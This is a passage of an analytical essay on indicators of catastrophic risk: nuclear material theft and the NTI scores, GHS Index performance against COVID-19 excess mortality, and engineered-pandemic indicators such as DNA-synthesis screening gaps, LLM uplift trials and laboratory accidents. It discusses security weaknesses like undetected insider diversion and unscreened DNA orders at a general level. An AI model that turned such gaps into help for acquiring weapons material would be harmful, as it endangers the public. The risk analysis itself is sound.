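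Economist Impact considers low scores appropriate for countries that publish nothing, because governments can supply missing information and their silence gives neighbours and the public less reason for confidence. India wasn't among the governments that responded officially in 2023. For Iran, Israel and North Korea, researchers used the sophistication of the armed forces as a stand-in for physical protection, and capped the result at 4 points out of 5.

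This defence works if the purpose is to reward openness, but it doesn't address the objection about theft, because the risk of theft depends on guards and locks, whatever the government has published. Separate scores for known protection and transparency would make it easier to distinguish countries with weak security from those that are merely secretive.

### Thefts that nobody finds

Too few thefts are known to apply the track-record test to any of these measures, and most of the known thefts predate the NTI Index. Analysts usually count about 20 confirmed cases of theft or smuggling of highly enriched uranium or plutonium since the early 1990s. The IAEA's database lists more than 4,200 incidents from 1993 to 2023, but most involve other radioactive material, and only about 350 had a probable connection to trafficking or malicious use.

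Some of the best-known cases are these:

| Year and place | Material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 1992, Podolsk, Russia | 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium | Police caught the thief by chance |
| 1994, Munich, Germany | 0.36 kg of plutonium | German agents posed as buyers |
| 1994, Prague, Czech Republic | 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium | Police found it in a car |
| 2011, Chișinău, Moldova | A few grams of highly enriched uranium | Police set up a fake purchase |

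None of these amounts was enough for a bomb. The Prague seizure, one of the largest, was about a ninth of a significant quantity. The record could still miss a larger theft, and the Podolsk case shows why. Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear laboratory there, took the uranium over several months in about two dozen amounts, each small enough to pass as normal production loss, and the laboratory didn't notice. Police found him with the uranium when they arrested acquaintances of his who had stolen batteries.

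In nearly all the known cases, nobody had reported the material missing before the authorities seized it. The number of seizures therefore depends on both the number of thefts and the share that police discover. If 20 thefts are known, the total could be very different:

| Share of thefts discovered | Total thefts implied | Thefts never found |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 5 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 |

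Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The seizures are also a biased sample. Most of the people caught were amateurs looking for a buyer, and police can catch such sellers by posing as buyers. A group that stole material for its own bomb would not need to find a buyer. Forensic tests suggest that uranium seized in Bulgaria in 1999, France in 2001 and Moldova in 2011 came from the same source. If so, somebody had probably kept a supply outside government control for more than a decade.

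The kilogram-sized seizures all date from the 1990s. The decline since then may be due to better security, particularly in Russia, where the United States paid for new fences, detectors and accounting systems. Alternatively, foreigners may hear about a smaller share of thefts, since most US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security ended in 2014. Better security is the more plausible explanation for the 2000s, when US experts were still working at many Russian sites, but there is much less evidence for the past decade.

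Checking inventories doesn't solve the problem, because large plants can't measure their material precisely enough. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A US government account of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired between 1944 and 2009 left about 2.4 tonnes unexplained. Measurement errors and residues stuck in pipes probably account for most of it, but 2.4 tonnes is 300 significant quantities, and no one could rule out the loss of one from the records alone.

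### Two estimates of the chance of an attack

Matthew Bunn of Harvard University tried to estimate the probability of a nuclear terrorist attack in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). His model includes the number of capable groups, how often they try to get a weapon or material, and their chances of success by different routes, such as insider theft or purchase on the black market. It also includes their chances of building a working bomb and delivering it. With inputs that Bunn considered plausible but very uncertain, the model gave about a 29% chance of an attack over ten years.

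That equals about 3.4% a year. Two groups that each make 0.3 attempts a year would produce it if they had a 20% chance of acquiring what they need, a 40% chance of then making a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering it:

2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 3.4%

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached a very different answer in *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008). He divided the task into 20 steps. The plotters must, for example, recruit insiders who don't betray them, get the material out of the country, assemble a skilled team, build the bomb in secret and transport it to the target. All 20 steps have to succeed, so if each had a 50% chance, the overall chance would be about one in a million. If each had a one-in-three chance, which Mueller found more realistic, it would be about one in 3.5 billion.

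These are chances for one attempt, whereas Bunn's result covers a decade of attempts by several groups, but the difference is still very large after allowing for that. In the example above, a single attempt has a 5.6% chance of success (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7), which is equivalent to about an 87% chance of success at each of Mueller's 20 steps. The table shows how sensitive the result is.

| Chance of success at each of 20 steps | Chance that the whole attempt succeeds |
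|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 87% | 6% |
| 95% | 36% |

Mueller's list usefully counters the idea that a group with stolen uranium is almost certain to succeed. His arithmetic is less convincing, because the steps aren't independent. A group able to recruit insiders and smuggle out the material is probably better than average at keeping secrets and hiring engineers. If 5% of groups are highly competent, with a 95% chance of success at each of the 20 steps, and the rest have a 50% chance at each, the average chance of completing an attempt is about 1.8%. Multiplying together the average chances at each step (52%) gives about 2 in a million, which is too low by a factor of nearly 8,000.

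The record since 2006 suggests, though not decisively, that the inputs in the Bunn example are too high. They imply a 12% chance each year that some group acquires what it needs. If so, the chance that no group would do so in 20 years is about 8% (0.88²⁰). There is no public evidence that any group has, although a successful thief might stay hidden. The absence of an attack is weaker evidence, because a 3.4% annual chance of attack would still leave about a 50% chance of 20 years without one.

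Neither the amount of fissile material nor the NTI Index directly estimates catastrophic risk. A crude bomb in a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but half a million deaths would be about 0.006% of humanity. To become a global catastrophe, such an attack would have to set off something larger, most obviously a nuclear war if a government blamed another state. Even at Bunn's estimate of a 3.4% chance of an attack each year, a one-in-100 chance of escalation would put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 0.03% a year. Stockpiles and NTI scores bear only on the chance of an attack, because escalation would depend on how quickly governments could identify the source of the material and whether their rivals believed them.

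## Case counts, vaccine coverage and preparedness scores tested by COVID-19

Known thefts of bomb material are too rare to test NTI's nuclear scores, but COVID-19 provided a test of its pandemic scores. In October 2019, NTI and its partners rated 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic, and COVID-19 began to spread a few months later. That test requires a fair measure of how badly each country fared, which reported case counts don't provide.

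### What a case count depends on

Since only tested and reported infections count, the total is the product of four quantities:

reported cases = infections × share tested × share of tests that detect the virus × share of results reported

If infections double while the share tested halves, the count stays the same.

Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared reported cases with estimates of total infections from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a US research centre. By the end of 2021, countries had reported about 5.3% of estimated infections worldwide. The share was 28.2% in high-income countries and 0.45% in sub-Saharan Africa. At these rates, the same number of infections would produce about 63 times as many reported cases in high-income countries as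 in sub-Saharan Africa.

The share also rose, from 2.7% in the first 100 days after each country's first case to 6.7% between days 300 and 500. Even if the number of infections had stayed constant, the count would have risen to about two and a half times its earlier level.

Counts lag behind infections too, because people take time to develop symptoms, get a test and receive the result. If the delay is *L* days and infections double every *d* days, then by the time a count appears, daily infections have grown by a factor of

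2^(*L*/*d*)

If infections double every four days and take 12 days to appear in case counts, they grow eightfold during the delay. Deaths appear later, and a 24-day delay allows 64-fold growth. Case counts are therefore most misleading early in a fast outbreak, when tests are scarce and action would help most. They are more useful for tracking one place over a few weeks, if testing stays steady.

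### Excess deaths as a fairer comparison

Deaths are harder to miss than infections, but official tolls leave out people who died without a diagnosis. Researchers get around this by estimating excess deaths:

excess deaths = deaths from all causes − deaths expected without the pandemic

Suppose a country expects 100,000 deaths in a year, records 115,000 and attributes 6,000 of them to COVID-19. Its official toll is then 40% of its 15,000 excess deaths. The gap is larger worldwide. Governments had reported just over seven million COVID-19 deaths by mid-2026, but by one estimate there had already been 27.3 million excess deaths by July 2024.

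Ledesma and colleagues estimate that official tolls included 38.7% of COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, using a narrower definition that counts only people with an active infection when they died. The share was 74.6% in high-income countries and 8.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. If two countries each had 200 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, the one with the high-income reporting rate would report 149 per 100,000 and the one with the sub-Saharan rate would report 18, making the second look about eight times safer.

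Excess deaths are also an imperfect measure, because they include deaths from postponed treatment and from any war or natural disaster in the same years. Calculating them requires good death records, which many countries lack. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) started with a dataset of 127 countries, but only 63 had unbroken monthly figures from 2015 to 2024. Where records are missing, researchers have to rely on models.

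Even good records can be hard to interpret. In the emerging economies that Jang and colleagues studied, deaths in 2020 and 2021 were typically about 10% above normal even after subtracting the official COVID-19 toll, compared with close to zero in advanced economies. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to disrupted healthcare, but undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths would produce the same pattern.

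### Routine vaccination and a new virus

Routine vaccine coverage is a poor guide to the risk from a new virus because the immune share in the herd immunity formula starts near zero, however many infants have been vaccinated against other diseases.

High coverage could still be a sign that a country can deliver a new vaccine once one exists, but the evidence for this is weak. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) compared 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* and found a correlation of −0.14 between countries' immunisation scores and their age-adjusted excess mortality, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between countries. The association was somewhat clearer after they adjusted for income. One reason to expect a weak link is that routine programmes are built around infants, whereas about 80% of reported COVID-19 deaths were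 among people aged 60 and over.

### An index published just before the pandemic

NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the research arm of The Economist produced the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. Researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each country and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The six categories are prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment, which covers conditions such as political stability, effective government and infrastructure.

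The average score in 2019 was 40.2, and fewer than 5% of countries reached the top tier for rapid response. The accompanying report warned about a fast-spreading respiratory disease and concluded that no country was fully prepared. That was correct, but low scores everywhere would have been consistent with almost any bad outcome. Comparing the ranking of countries with their actual outcomes was a harder test, which the scores at first seemed to fail.

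The United States and Britain had the two highest scores on the Global Health Security Index, and both suffered badly in 2020. In *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of 0.31 between countries' index scores and their reported deaths per million in the first half of that year. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization tool for assessing preparedness. In *Explaining covid-19 performance*, Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.35 between index scores and reported death rates up to October 2020. These correlations are modest, but they have the wrong sign, since countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues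 (2020) also found that the index predicted performance poorly among OECD members, which are mostly rich countries.

The result depended partly on when researchers looked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and reported death rates early in the pandemic for the larger European Union countries and Britain. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's designers would have expected.

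### Why the sign changed

Under-reporting explains much of the early result. Countries with better laboratories and health services score higher on the index and also detect more of their cases. Ledesma and colleagues estimate that a 10% higher score goes with a 15% higher share of infections reported and an 11% higher share of deaths reported. Age also explains part of the result, because high-scoring countries tend to be rich and have older populations.

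The table shows how these corrections change the association. Each figure is the difference in death rates that goes with a 10% higher score, after adjusting for income.

| Measure of deaths | 100 days after first case | 300 days after first case |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | +3% | +9% |
| Estimated total COVID-19 deaths | −7% | −1% |
| Estimated total, adjusted for age | −16% | −10% |

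The first two rows are statistically consistent with no association. Only the age-adjusted figures suggest a benefit, and the one at 300 days is borderline.

The 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues applied the same idea to excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. For each country, they calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at US death rates for each age group

Suppose two countries each have 200 excess deaths per 100,000 people, but US rates applied to their age structures would predict 300 in the older country and 60 in the younger one. The ratios of actual to predicted deaths are 0.67 and 3.3, so the younger country did far worse for its age structure. Adjusting for age in this way changed the correlation between GHS scores and excess mortality from 0.11 to −0.39. With income held constant, the ratio was 0.21 lower for each additional five points on the index. The world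 average ratio was 1.79.

This reversal depends on which estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues used IHME's estimates, and the association disappeared when they substituted those of the World Health Organization or The Economist. They note that the other two models rely more heavily on reported deaths, which could carry over some of the undercounting. But if IHME's model overestimates deaths in countries with poor records, which tend to score low, it would create an association between higher scores and fewer deaths. Several of the study's authors also worked for NTI, so independent tests are especially valuable.

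Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, used machine learning to separate factors that simple correlations mix together. They concluded that the early paradox came largely from misclassified deaths, older populations and the virus's earlier arrival in high-scoring countries, which gave them less time to learn from others.

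#### Islands

Many islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, whatever the state of their hospitals. *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021) used regression to compare excess mortality in up to 128 countries at several points after their first case. The regression included 12 indicators from the Global Health Security Index and outside factors such as age and corruption. After 500 days, islands had about 121 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than other countries with similar characteristics.

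Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, describe a 2025 study that analysed 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions separately. It compared 2019 index scores with age-adjusted excess mortality for 2020–2021, controlling for income and corruption. Outside the islands, a jurisdiction with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. On the islands, the score made no detectable difference. Average excess mortality was 59 per 100,000 on islands and 193 elsewhere.

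Mixing the two groups had hidden part of the association, since many small islands have both low scores and low mortality. Countries lost points for having recently restricted trade or travel because of disease, a policy that may have protected these islands. Rose and colleagues found that higher scores on this indicator were associated with more deaths.

#### Income and government

Richer countries have higher scores and had lower age-adjusted excess mortality. *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, published in July 2026, shows the same pattern. The index could seem to predict deaths only because it measures wealth. Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures*, argued that validation studies must properly account for income.

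Jang and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence for this concern. Across 59 countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was no longer statistically significant in most years. Splitting a small sample makes a real effect harder to detect, and Boyd's team found an association in a larger sample after adjusting for income. But Jang and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that score differences between similar countries mean much.

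The index's biosecurity indicator covers the protection of dangerous pathogens in laboratories, which has no obvious effect on a virus already spreading among people. Yet in Ledesma and colleagues' 2023 data, it had a correlation of −0.28 with age-adjusted mortality. The association was no longer clear once they adjusted for income. Some of the index's apparent success therefore probably reflects the general capacity of rich, well-run states.

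The quality of government seems to matter for mortality, apart from income. The risk environment category had the strongest correlation with mortality, at −0.59, and was the only one whose association held with all three sets of excess-death estimates. Rose and colleagues found lower mortality in countries with less perceived corruption and more social cohesion. The role of trust is less certain. Public confidence in government was associated with lower mortality in the 2023 study, but trust in the government's health advice had no clear association after adjusting for income.

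Leaders also had to use the capacities they had. The United States scored highly for its trained epidemiologists, but political interference kept its public health agency from applying their expertise, according to Baum, Freeman and colleagues. The country ranked only 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted mortality in the 2023 study. New Zealand, 35th on the 2019 index, closed its border and had some of the lowest mortality in that group.

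### Whether prediction is the right test

Defenders of preparedness measures argue that predicting deaths was never their main purpose. Some exist to hold governments to their obligations under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting and controlling outbreaks. Others help governments and donors find gaps. They say the capacities being measured are necessary for a good response but not sufficient, and a measure can identify a missing laboratory without predicting whether a president will listen to scientists. Governments can also hold each other to a promise to build laboratories, while a promise to have good leaders would be hard to enforce. Rose and colleagues compare the index to a check on whether a building has working fire alarms, which is worth doing even though people may ignore the alarm.

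Critics reply that a measure of preparedness should be related to how countries perform in an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up to review the handling of COVID-19, called for these measures to be fundamentally reassessed and aligned with performance under real stress. Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues, in *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, argue that economic inequality has predicted pandemic outcomes and preparedness measures have not. Their claim that studies found no association between preparedness measures and outcomes is too strong given the later research. The index's 2021 edition also includes inequality, so their evidence may support changing the weights.

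The defence works for a checklist of what a health ministry lacks. It is less convincing for a single score and a public ranking, which invite people to conclude that the top country is the safest. The GHS Index website also makes a broader claim, that the data help donors increase the impact of their investments. That is true only if improving the scored capacities reduces harm. *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) offers encouraging evidence on one type of harm. It followed 191 countries over time, and Boyd and colleagues summarise the result as showing that higher scores prevented declines in childhood vaccination from 2020 to 2022. This supports the index as a measure of how well routine services withstand a shock.

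### The 2021 and 2026 revisions

The latest global edition dates from 2021 and has 171 questions. In July 2026 NTI, Brown University's Pandemic Center and other partners released a successor for Africa, with 190 questions and scores for all 54 countries. NTI's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* gives an average score of 41.5, nearly 30% higher than five years earlier. Scores rose by at least one point in 52 countries.

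The improvement may be less reassuring than it looks, because the continental average rose in every category except the risk environment, which had the strongest link to COVID-19 mortality. Countries also scored an average of 56.5 for developing vaccines and treatments but 20.7 for deploying them. Testing the new scores against a future epidemic will require better death records, since official tolls in sub-Saharan Africa missed more than 90% of COVID-19 deaths.

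Average scores were lowest for biosecurity (14.9), biosafety (18.2) and oversight of research that could be misused (1.9). Comparing national death tolls from COVID-19 can't show how much these weaknesses matter, because a secure laboratory protects the whole world from an accident or theft that could start a pandemic.

### What one pandemic can show about a far worse one

COVID-19 killed about 0.3% of humanity, based on the estimate of 27.3 million deaths. Kemp and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of a quarter of the world's population, which would mean more than 70 times as many deaths. Extrapolating the COVID-19 results to that scale gives very different answers depending on the method.

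Suppose a pandemic would kill 25% of a country's people. If a preparedness score 10 points higher cut deaths by about 27%, as in Boyd and colleagues' example, the toll would fall to 18%. But their model used the cube root of mortality, and applying its formula directly lowers the toll only to about 24%. Both versions fit the COVID-19 data equally well because no country's losses came close to 25%.

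The 2023 study is also a weaker test than its 183 countries suggest, because they all faced the same disease in the same years. COVID-19 mostly killed older people. A disease that mainly killed children would hit young populations hardest and could completely change the ranking of countries. A much deadlier disease might keep nurses, lorry drivers and power station workers at home, so that hospitals and laboratories that scored well lacked the staff to operate. Fear might also make people accept restrictions that many resisted in 2020. The COVID-19 data don't show which effect would be stronger.

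Even in COVID-19, which had a low fatality rate, the country with the highest preparedness score did worse than most of its rich peers. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a country would cope with a far deadlier pandemic, in which its government would have less chance to correct early mistakes.

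## Candidate indicators of engineered pandemic risk

COVID-19 death tolls reflect how countries respond to a pandemic, but they are little help in judging the chance of an engineered one, caused by a pathogen that people have modified or built. Natural outbreaks usually begin when an animal virus infects people, and their frequency depends on farming, land use and travel. An engineered pandemic would require somebody to make a pathogen and release it, deliberately or by accident. The chance of this happening depends on skills, equipment, motives and laboratory safety, which can all change while the number of natural outbreaks stays the same.

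No engineered pandemic is on record. Scientists first combined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, so the record excludes only constant annual rates above about 6%, by the 3/*n* bound. The tools have changed so much since then that the early decades are poor evidence about current risk.

### Laboratory escapes and disputed origins

Natural pathogens have escaped from laboratories and caused outbreaks. In 1978 smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a photographer who worked in the same building. An accident at a Soviet military plant in 1979 released anthrax and killed more than 60 people. Researchers caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing infections spread to other people. The closest precedent for a human-caused pandemic is the H1N1 flu of 1977, which was almost identical to strains from the 1950s. Many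 researchers suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, though nobody has established how it got out.

Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, which many virologists regard as strong evidence of a natural origin. Wuhan also has a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, and several intelligence agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory-related origin, mostly with low confidence. In 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that the evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory origin without data that China had not shared. A laboratory origin would not in itself show that anyone had engineered the virus.

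With so little direct evidence, analysts have to rely on indirect indicators of how many people could make a dangerous pathogen (access), how often laboratories fail to contain one (accidents), and how quickly the world could stop its spread (defence).

### Access

Laboratories buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which screen orders by checking the customer and comparing the requested sequence with known dangerous ones. The share of orders screened should help predict whether a supplier would notice a dangerous order. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, cites expert estimates that 20% of orders go unscreened. NTI infers the same figure from the estimated 80% market share of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily.

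That number may be out of date. When the consortium launched in 2009, its five founders already claimed 80% of the market, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*. Either the share has hardly changed while the industry spread around the world, or people keep repeating an old estimate. Market share also differs from the share of dangerous orders that suppliers would stop. The two would match only if such orders were spread evenly across suppliers and every check worked.

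Screening rules have changed little. The Biden and Trump administrations both told recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen, but ARI notes that the United States has no universal requirement. Panjabi (2026) wrote in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January.

The price of synthetic DNA is easier to follow because suppliers advertise it. It has fallen from roughly ten dollars per letter of genetic code around 2000 to ten cents or less, and NTI warns that cheaper and more widespread synthesis increases the risk of misuse. But price is a weak guide to further changes in risk, because DNA is now a small part of the cost of laboratory work and a lower price doesn't make the buyer more skilled.

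Researchers have also started to measure uplift, the difference that AI makes to what people can do, and it is large on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, with those who had only ordinary internet access. The LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though they made no clear difference on one long-answer virology test. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

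The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs. Participants worked alone for eight weeks with a harmless virus, on tasks that stand in for reconstructing a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

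So few people succeeded that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Its result is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, and an analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The models in the trial are also well over a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' chats and notebooks. In the original results, 56 people in the LLM group appeared to have got one planning step right, but the reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan. Twelve people succeeded at the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled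 participants. The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models, though it is good evidence about those from mid-2025.

Automation could widen access even if novices never learn laboratory skills. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that such agents can take the first steps in operating specialised biological software. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Shanghai laboratory where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build, supply and sometimes repair the laboratory, and Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous there.

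### Accidents

The usual indicator of accident risk is the number of laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023) reports that the number in operation, under construction or planned rose from 59 to 69 in two years. There had been about 25 a decade earlier, according to The Japan Times (2023). About 75% of the BSL-4 laboratories in operation were in cities, where an escaped pathogen could spread more easily, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023).

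Filippa Lentzos, who co-founded the project that counts these laboratories, argues that risk grows with the number of laboratories and people handling dangerous pathogens, as quoted in Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Growing number of high-security pathogen labs around world raises concerns* (2023). That is true if everything else stays the same. But

expected releases = number of laboratories × releases per laboratory

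An increase from 59 to 69 laboratories is a rise of 17%, but if better practices cut expected releases per laboratory by 20%, total expected releases would fall by about 6%. The count also omits most laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, including those in Singapore and Beijing where researchers caught SARS.

Measures of oversight are meant to capture the second factor. The King's College London team scored countries on their rules and found that many of those building new laboratories in Asia did poorly. The weakest area was oversight of research that people could misuse. These scores have the same limitation as NTI's nuclear index, because they measure what a government requires, not what laboratory staff do.

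Incident reports are closer to actual performance, but few countries publish them. In the United States, laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins typically report around 200 possible releases a year, mostly possible exposures of staff. A rising number could mean that staff are reporting a larger share of incidents. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* warns that workers who fear reprisals may not report incidents. Suppose a country has 500 incidents a year and staff report 20% of them. If a no-blame system raises that share to 50% while incidents fall to 400, reports double from 100 to 200 even though safety has improved.

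AI could make the number of laboratories a less reliable indicator of pandemic risk. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) argues that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability as AI expands what researchers can do. If AI lets each laboratory run more hazardous experiments, accidents could increase even if the number of laboratories stays the same.

### Defence

Defence indicators apply whether a pathogen is natural, stolen or engineered. Genetic sequencing capacity helps predict how quickly scientists would identify an unfamiliar pathogen, because sequencing can work without a test designed for that pathogen. WHO estimated that 68% of countries had this capacity in January 2022, up from 54% ten months earlier. This figure can overstate how well countries monitor disease, since a laboratory with a sequencer may receive few samples.

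Time to detection is a more direct measure. Under the 7-1-7 target, which many health ministries have adopted, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more day and complete its first response within another seven. For COVID-19, about four weeks passed between the first known illnesses and China's report to WHO on 31 December 2019. Averages can look too good because they leave out undetected outbreaks. Investigators also have to estimate when each outbreak began. Ghani argues in *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness* that the ability to detect and respond is falling behind the risks.

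Detecting an outbreak earlier can mean it is much smaller when the response begins. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 infections and the total doubles every four days. The total will be 10,240 if health officials detect the outbreak on day 40, but 1,280 if they detect it on day 28. Suppose also that in both cases masks and other measures immediately lengthen the doubling time to 20 days while developers work on a vaccine. The first COVID-19 vaccine to win emergency approval after large trials took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The 100 Days Mission, an international initiative, aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days.

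| Day of detection | Infections at detection | 100 days later | 326 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10,240 | 330,000 | 830 million |
| 28 | 1,280 | 41,000 | 100 million |

Detecting the outbreak 12 days earlier cuts infections eightfold throughout. The calculation ignores growing immunity, which would reduce the largest figures. Early detection and fast vaccines also depend on slowing the spread. If infections kept doubling every four days, 100 days would allow 25 doublings, a more than 30-million-fold increase, and the virus would run out of people to infect long before a vaccine arrived.

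Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) reports that the 100-day goal is still out of reach in many areas. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* finds that research funding has fallen for most pathogens and that most products in development are stuck in the first phase of human trials. Progress against a list of known pathogens may also be a poor guide to readiness for an engineered one. Funding for platform technologies, which developers can adapt to new pathogens, is more relevant and has held up better, but most of it comes from the US government. The Secretariat's mandate ends in 2027, so this indicator may soon have no one to compile it.

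Stocks of protective equipment help predict whether nurses, food workers and power station staff could keep working before a vaccine exists. Respirators can be used without knowing which airborne pathogen is spreading, so they are especially useful against an unfamiliar one. In March 2020 the US federal stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. No global figure for current stocks is widely used, and it is unclear whether stocks are growing or shrinking. A simple count could also overstate protection, because masks deteriorate in storage and may be far from the people who need them.

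### Expert estimates

None of these indicators gives a probability, so researchers have asked experts for one. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

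Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey therefore implies that the risk was already nearer 1.5%. However, the laboratory trial suggests that test scores overstated how much the models of the time could help novices. Another weakness is that only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of that trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 27% of people with LLMs would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median prediction of 40%. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

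*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The last column of the table gives estimates for the case where AI provides substantially more help, which each study defines differently.

| Estimate | Annual chance at baseline | With more helpful AI |
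|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The first two rows cover accidents as well as attacks, and the last two cover only lone attackers. The estimates look similar partly because they are medians. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

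Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey also thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. This supports using screening as an indicator, though the survey didn't separate its effect from that of the AI safeguards.

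These figures mostly cover events far below the threshold for a global catastrophe. Losing a quarter of humanity would mean about 2 billion deaths, 20,000 times the survey's threshold. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic caused by such an attack is 2.5 million deaths, and the upper estimate is 10 million. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on 169 forecasters who considered larger disasters in 2022. Both experts and superforecasters rated biological risks as less likely than nuclear war or AI to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

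### Whether access or intent is the limit

Access indicators are useful only if a lack of ability prevents attacks. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments exaggerate the protection provided by tacit knowledge, the skill gained only through practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience. Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts to use biological weapons offer some support for the importance of access.

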